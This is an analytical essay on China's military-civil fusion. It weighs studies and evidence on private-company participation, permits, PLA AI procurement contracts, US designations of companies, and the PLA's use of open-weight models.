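In 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared military-civil fusion in China and the United States across four channels through which the civilian and military sectors can support each other: research, technology, infrastructure and finance. He found China well behind, which supports Kania and Laskai's view of the American record. But this doesn't mean that China is behind in weapons, and the finance results are hard to interpret because outside money can strengthen a monopoly.

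In *Can “China Model” Compete?*, Jaehwan Lim of Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo used an original dataset of policy documents to examine whether Xi's upgraded strategy had led to action. Lim sees fusion as a new type of industrial policy meant to make China's high-tech industries more competitive, and thinks a focus on technology transfer and military modernization is too narrow. Even so, he found that the strategy had "fallen far short" of hopes for cooperation between the defense and commercial sectors.

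Lim's conclusion matches that of Cheung and Hagt, who relied more on interviews and financial data, and this agreement makes both more believable. However, policy documents can miss changes in practice, since a factory can start buying from a private supplier without any new document.

Timing is a problem for all these studies. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Zi Yang, 2021) cautioned that the results of such a long and broad program might not be clear in the short run. For example, a company that joined a weapons project in 2018 might have had nothing in service when Cheung and Hagt finished their report.

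A few important suppliers can also go unnoticed in national averages. Some private firms play down their defense work to avoid attention, according to people Cheung and Hagt interviewed. They could see that the military was gaining a significant amount of technology from projects in fields such as AI and robotics, but could not tell to what extent private companies were actively taking part. Cheung and Hagt wrote that finding out would require studying the companies in more depth.

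## What company counts, licenses and military contracts show

About 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies, or 3,000 out of 150,000, did defense work in 2019. In their CNAS brief, Kania and Laskai compare this with an estimate of under 1 percent for 2010 and call the increase "only marginal progress".

Both numbers are poorly supported. Kania and Laskai cite Stone and Wood's study and its sources for the 2 percent figure, so the two works do not independently confirm it. In 2023 Kania cited a January 9, 2019, article in China Youth Daily, an official newspaper, about one private company's efforts to enter the defense market. Given the article's date, the figure must describe 2018 or earlier. The 2010 estimate comes from a book that Cheung edited and may define defense work differently.

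If the two figures are comparable, the share at least doubled in less than ten years, so "marginal" describes its growth poorly, although it is a fair description of its size.

The total of 150,000 is also a problem because most of these companies make nothing the military needs, so the percentage would be low even if every useful supplier took part. If only 15,000 of them had a product of military value, the same 3,000 companies would be 20 percent of the relevant group. The percentage also gives a small component workshop the same weight as Huawei. Kania acknowledged in 2023 that a few important contributors can matter more than the number of companies.

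The 2 percent figure also can't be compared with the figures Chinese state media often report for the United States, where they say 85 percent of the military's core technology comes from the private sector and 80 percent of its suppliers also sell commercially. The US figures are shares of what the military buys and of the companies it buys from, while the Chinese figure is a share of all private high-tech companies, most of which no military would deal with.

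### Counting permits

Permits are easier to count than defense work because an agency issues them. Weinstein (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited PLA data on private companies qualified as defense contractors. There were just over 500 in 2013 and more than 2,300 according to a report published in 2019. This is the strongest sign of growth in the early evidence. Kania and Laskai also give the total of more than 2,300, citing a November 2018 document.

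The figures for a second permit, for research and production of weapons and equipment, are less impressive. According to Kania and Laskai, about 1,000 private companies held it at the beginning of 2016, only 300 more than in 2010. Many companies probably hold both permits, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Neither total includes every supplier. Only some suppliers need the weapons permit, and a company that sells a sensor to a conglomerate's supplier may not appear in any count. However, a permit only shows that a company is allowed to compete for military work, which it might never win.

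To show that few companies take part, Kania and Laskai write that Mianyang, the nuclear weapons city in Sichuan, reported only 500 military-civil fusion companies at the beginning of 2020. That figure was probably a target, because the article they cite dates from March 2019.

Emily Weinstein, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agreed with Kania and Laskai that fusion was far from complete. Chinese experts described slow progress in bringing private companies into defense. Defense technologies also moved slowly into the civilian economy. By one Chinese estimate, only 15 percent found commercial uses, compared with 50 to 60 percent in developed countries.

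But Weinstein thought that, for such a large undertaking, signs of progress were more useful to policymakers than a test of completion. On this view, people who stress how little China has achieved underestimate where it is going. The disagreement is mostly about whether the level or the trend in similar data matters. The level of participation, which was low, matters for deciding whether to treat every Chinese company as a military supplier. Planning for the PLA of 2030 depends on the trend, and contractor permits more than quadrupled in about five years.

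Weinstein also described channels that a count of private companies leaves out. Chinese universities own holding companies that do defense research and production. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the defense industry, had ten wholly owned subsidiaries. In August 2020 the US government put one of them on its export blacklist for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of PLA programs. Because state universities own such companies, their military work would not raise the 2 percent figure.

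### Why companies stayed away

Before October 2017, a private company needed up to four licenses to join the defense supply chain. Getting them could take several years and cost as much as 1 million yuan (about $141,000), according to Kania and Laskai. Some Chinese critics complained that a company also had to maintain its secrecy qualifications for three years before it could apply for the others. That rule alone would exclude most start-ups, whose technology might be out of date by the time they qualified.

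In 2017 the PLA's Equipment Development Department merged two of the licenses, leaving three. According to Weinstein, this saved about six months. A 2018 plan tried to remove conflicts between military and civilian technical standards, which can force a company to make two versions of one product. Kania said in 2023 that companies had also not understood at first what the military wanted or how it bought things, a problem that fewer forms would not have solved.

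The largest technology companies could easily afford 1 million yuan, but their ownership was an obstacle. At the time of the CNAS brief, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licenses. Even an owner's foreign spouse could disqualify a company. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the US stock market and relisted in China, apparently in part to qualify for national security work. Doing the same would have been expensive for most companies with large foreign shareholders.

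The other deterrents, better-paid commercial work and the risk to overseas business, mattered most to companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which had a lot to lose abroad. A small drone software company with no foreign customers would have less reason to hesitate.

Kania and Laskai also give examples of companies resisting the state. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then printed the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring program. They also cite research finding that even state-owned companies do not always follow Party orders, and that those that comply often do so only symbolically.

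Didi, Tencent and Alibaba were dealing with civilian regulators, not the PLA. They were also protecting data that their businesses depended on, whereas a military contract would have brought them money. The examples predate Beijing's crackdown on large technology companies, which began in late 2020. They show that Chinese companies could sometimes delay or refuse regulators' requests, but not how Didi would have responded to a request from the PLA.

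### The large technology companies

Kania and Laskai found links between the best-known companies and the military. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a defense conglomerate. The laboratory reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, helped the Equipment Development Department run a machine-reading contest that focused on military intelligence.

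There is less evidence on Alibaba. Its cloud business apparently supported data centers meant to promote fusion, and one of its vice presidents attended a conference on military big data. Huawei worked on 5G with a PLA information engineering university. Kania and Laskai call the rest of Huawei's relationship with the military opaque, and report suspicions that it went further than the company's executives had admitted.

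These links vary greatly in importance. A joint laboratory for command and control is military research by almost any definition, while attendance at a conference may lead to nothing. None of the links shows what the PLA received. They do show that China's leading AI companies had not kept entirely apart from the military, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 percent figure, in which these four companies would count for almost nothing.

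By 2023 Kania thought that the share of companies taking part had risen since 2019, though the estimates were incomplete and the share was probably still small. Fusion had advanced further in emerging industries than in traditional weapons. Kania mentioned a Chinese report that the "rate" of military-civil fusion in the country's first domestically developed aircraft carrier was nearly 80 percent, but noted that the report did not explain how the rate was calculated. This figure deserves no more trust than the provincial fusion coefficients that Stone and Wood describe.

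### Who won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

The best newer evidence comes from the PLA's own purchasing. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to select the notices and extract details, and checked a subset by hand. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, simulators, data processing and logistics systems.

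In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where they could, then looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won two or more. They sorted the 338 into state-owned companies, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership on their websites.

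| Group | Organizations | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

More than a quarter of the notices gave no price, so the contract values are incomplete. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. They averaged roughly $415,000 each over the two years, compared with about $6 million for each state-owned company. China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. The CSET study therefore supports Cheung's account of the conglomerates' dominance, even in a new technology where commercial companies might have had an advantage.

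Of the 243 nontraditional vendors, 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to a company. This is some evidence against the idea that small companies can't get in. About two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy. Those were also boom years for Chinese start-ups in general, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused the increase.

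If the companies that won only one contract were of similar types, around a thousand nontraditional vendors sold the PLA something related to AI in two years. That is a rough guess, but it is large compared with the 2,300 private companies that held the contractor permit for all kinds of equipment in 2018. It can't replace the 2 percent figure, because a company may win a small data-processing contract without working on weapons.

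Most of the companies are specialists. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, 20, including work on speech translation and a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won $572,622 for a big data analysis and AI system. Weinstein reported that in 2019 the chairman of Lyncon, a drone maker in Xi'an, said fusion policy had greatly helped the industry and that defense companies were approaching Lyncon about working together. Company heads have reason to praise government policy, but Lyncon did later win three military contracts.

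Sichuan Tengden is the most important case for Cheung and Hagt's test of whether a private company has led a major weapons program. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. A medium-sized drone is a much smaller undertaking than a fighter or a destroyer, but Tengden did more than supply parts as a third-tier contractor.

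Tengden also shows that some of these companies are private only in a loose sense. A former deputy director of the state-owned institute that designed the J-10 fighter founded it, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. The company counts as nontraditional because it does not describe itself as state-owned. McFaul and colleagues say that many of their vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Their results are therefore better evidence that the PLA has new suppliers than that those suppliers are independent of the government.

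The study's win rates don't show whether newcomers had a fair chance. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned companies won 63 percent, which McFaul and colleagues take as a challenge to the view that state-owned companies face little competition. But they calculated these rates only for organizations that had won at least two contracts, which excludes the more than 2,200 of 3,789 bidders that won nothing. The notices also leave out all but the three most competitive bids.

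The sample leaves out classified purchases and covers only a small part of the PLA's published ones. The contracts with known prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Secret contracts for major weapons probably go mostly to the conglomerates, so nontraditional vendors' share of all military AI work may well be smaller than their share of the sample. But the sample could also understate their share, because a company that does well on a public contract can go on to win work that the PLA never advertises.

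McFaul and colleagues write that follow-on military contracts awarded without open bidding can pay better than civilian sales, where competition keeps prices down, and that registered suppliers get subsidies and prestige. Kania and Laskai had stressed that commercial work was often more lucrative. Both can be right, since Alibaba had little to gain from a $170,000 contract, but one that size might be worth having for a small company in a crowded market, especially if it led to more.

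Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' defense ties rated it low risk. The universities are public, so they don't add to the count of private companies, but they are part of the civilian research system that fusion is meant to open to the military.

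### Listings and downloaded models

A contract is good evidence that a supplier agreed to work for the PLA. Other records that people cite as proof of fusion show less. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years and found that the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to support decisions and combine sensor data. These requests are evidence of demand, but they don't show that anyone could supply what the PLA wanted.

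A US designation is a judgment by the American government about a company. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025), who chaired three congressional committees, asked him to add more companies. They cited a Reuters report that the Pentagon already wanted to add Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The June 2026 list named Baidu.

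The law defines contributors to fusion broadly, including companies that hold military production licenses and companies affiliated with China's industry ministry through research projects. Baidu's laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group would be a reason for concern under almost any definition. But a company can meet the legal definition without having sold the PLA anything, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how many companies supply the Chinese military.

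The PLA's use of a company's product can show even less about the company. Kania mentioned reports that PLA troops had trained for urban warfare with the RoboMaster S1, a small ground robot from the drone maker DJI. An army can buy such a robot in a shop. It does not even need a seller for open-weight AI models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

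In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) and the House Committee on Homeland Security announced a joint investigation into the risks of adopting Chinese AI models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. A report by House committees that November covered the PLA's use of DeepSeek and Qwen, and visits to Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. A visit at least involves contact with the company, but the PLA could run a downloaded copy of Qwen without Alibaba's cooperation and perhaps without its knowledge.

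Kania and Laskai had similarly noted that the military could use the AI platforms that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek opened to outside users, as it could use American ones. But a capable model is useful to the PLA whether or not its maker cooperated. Someone still has to adapt it to military data and connect it to military systems, and some of the small vendors in the contract notices sell that kind of work. A company like Alibaba could therefore contribute a great deal to Chinese military AI without applying for a license or bidding for a contract.
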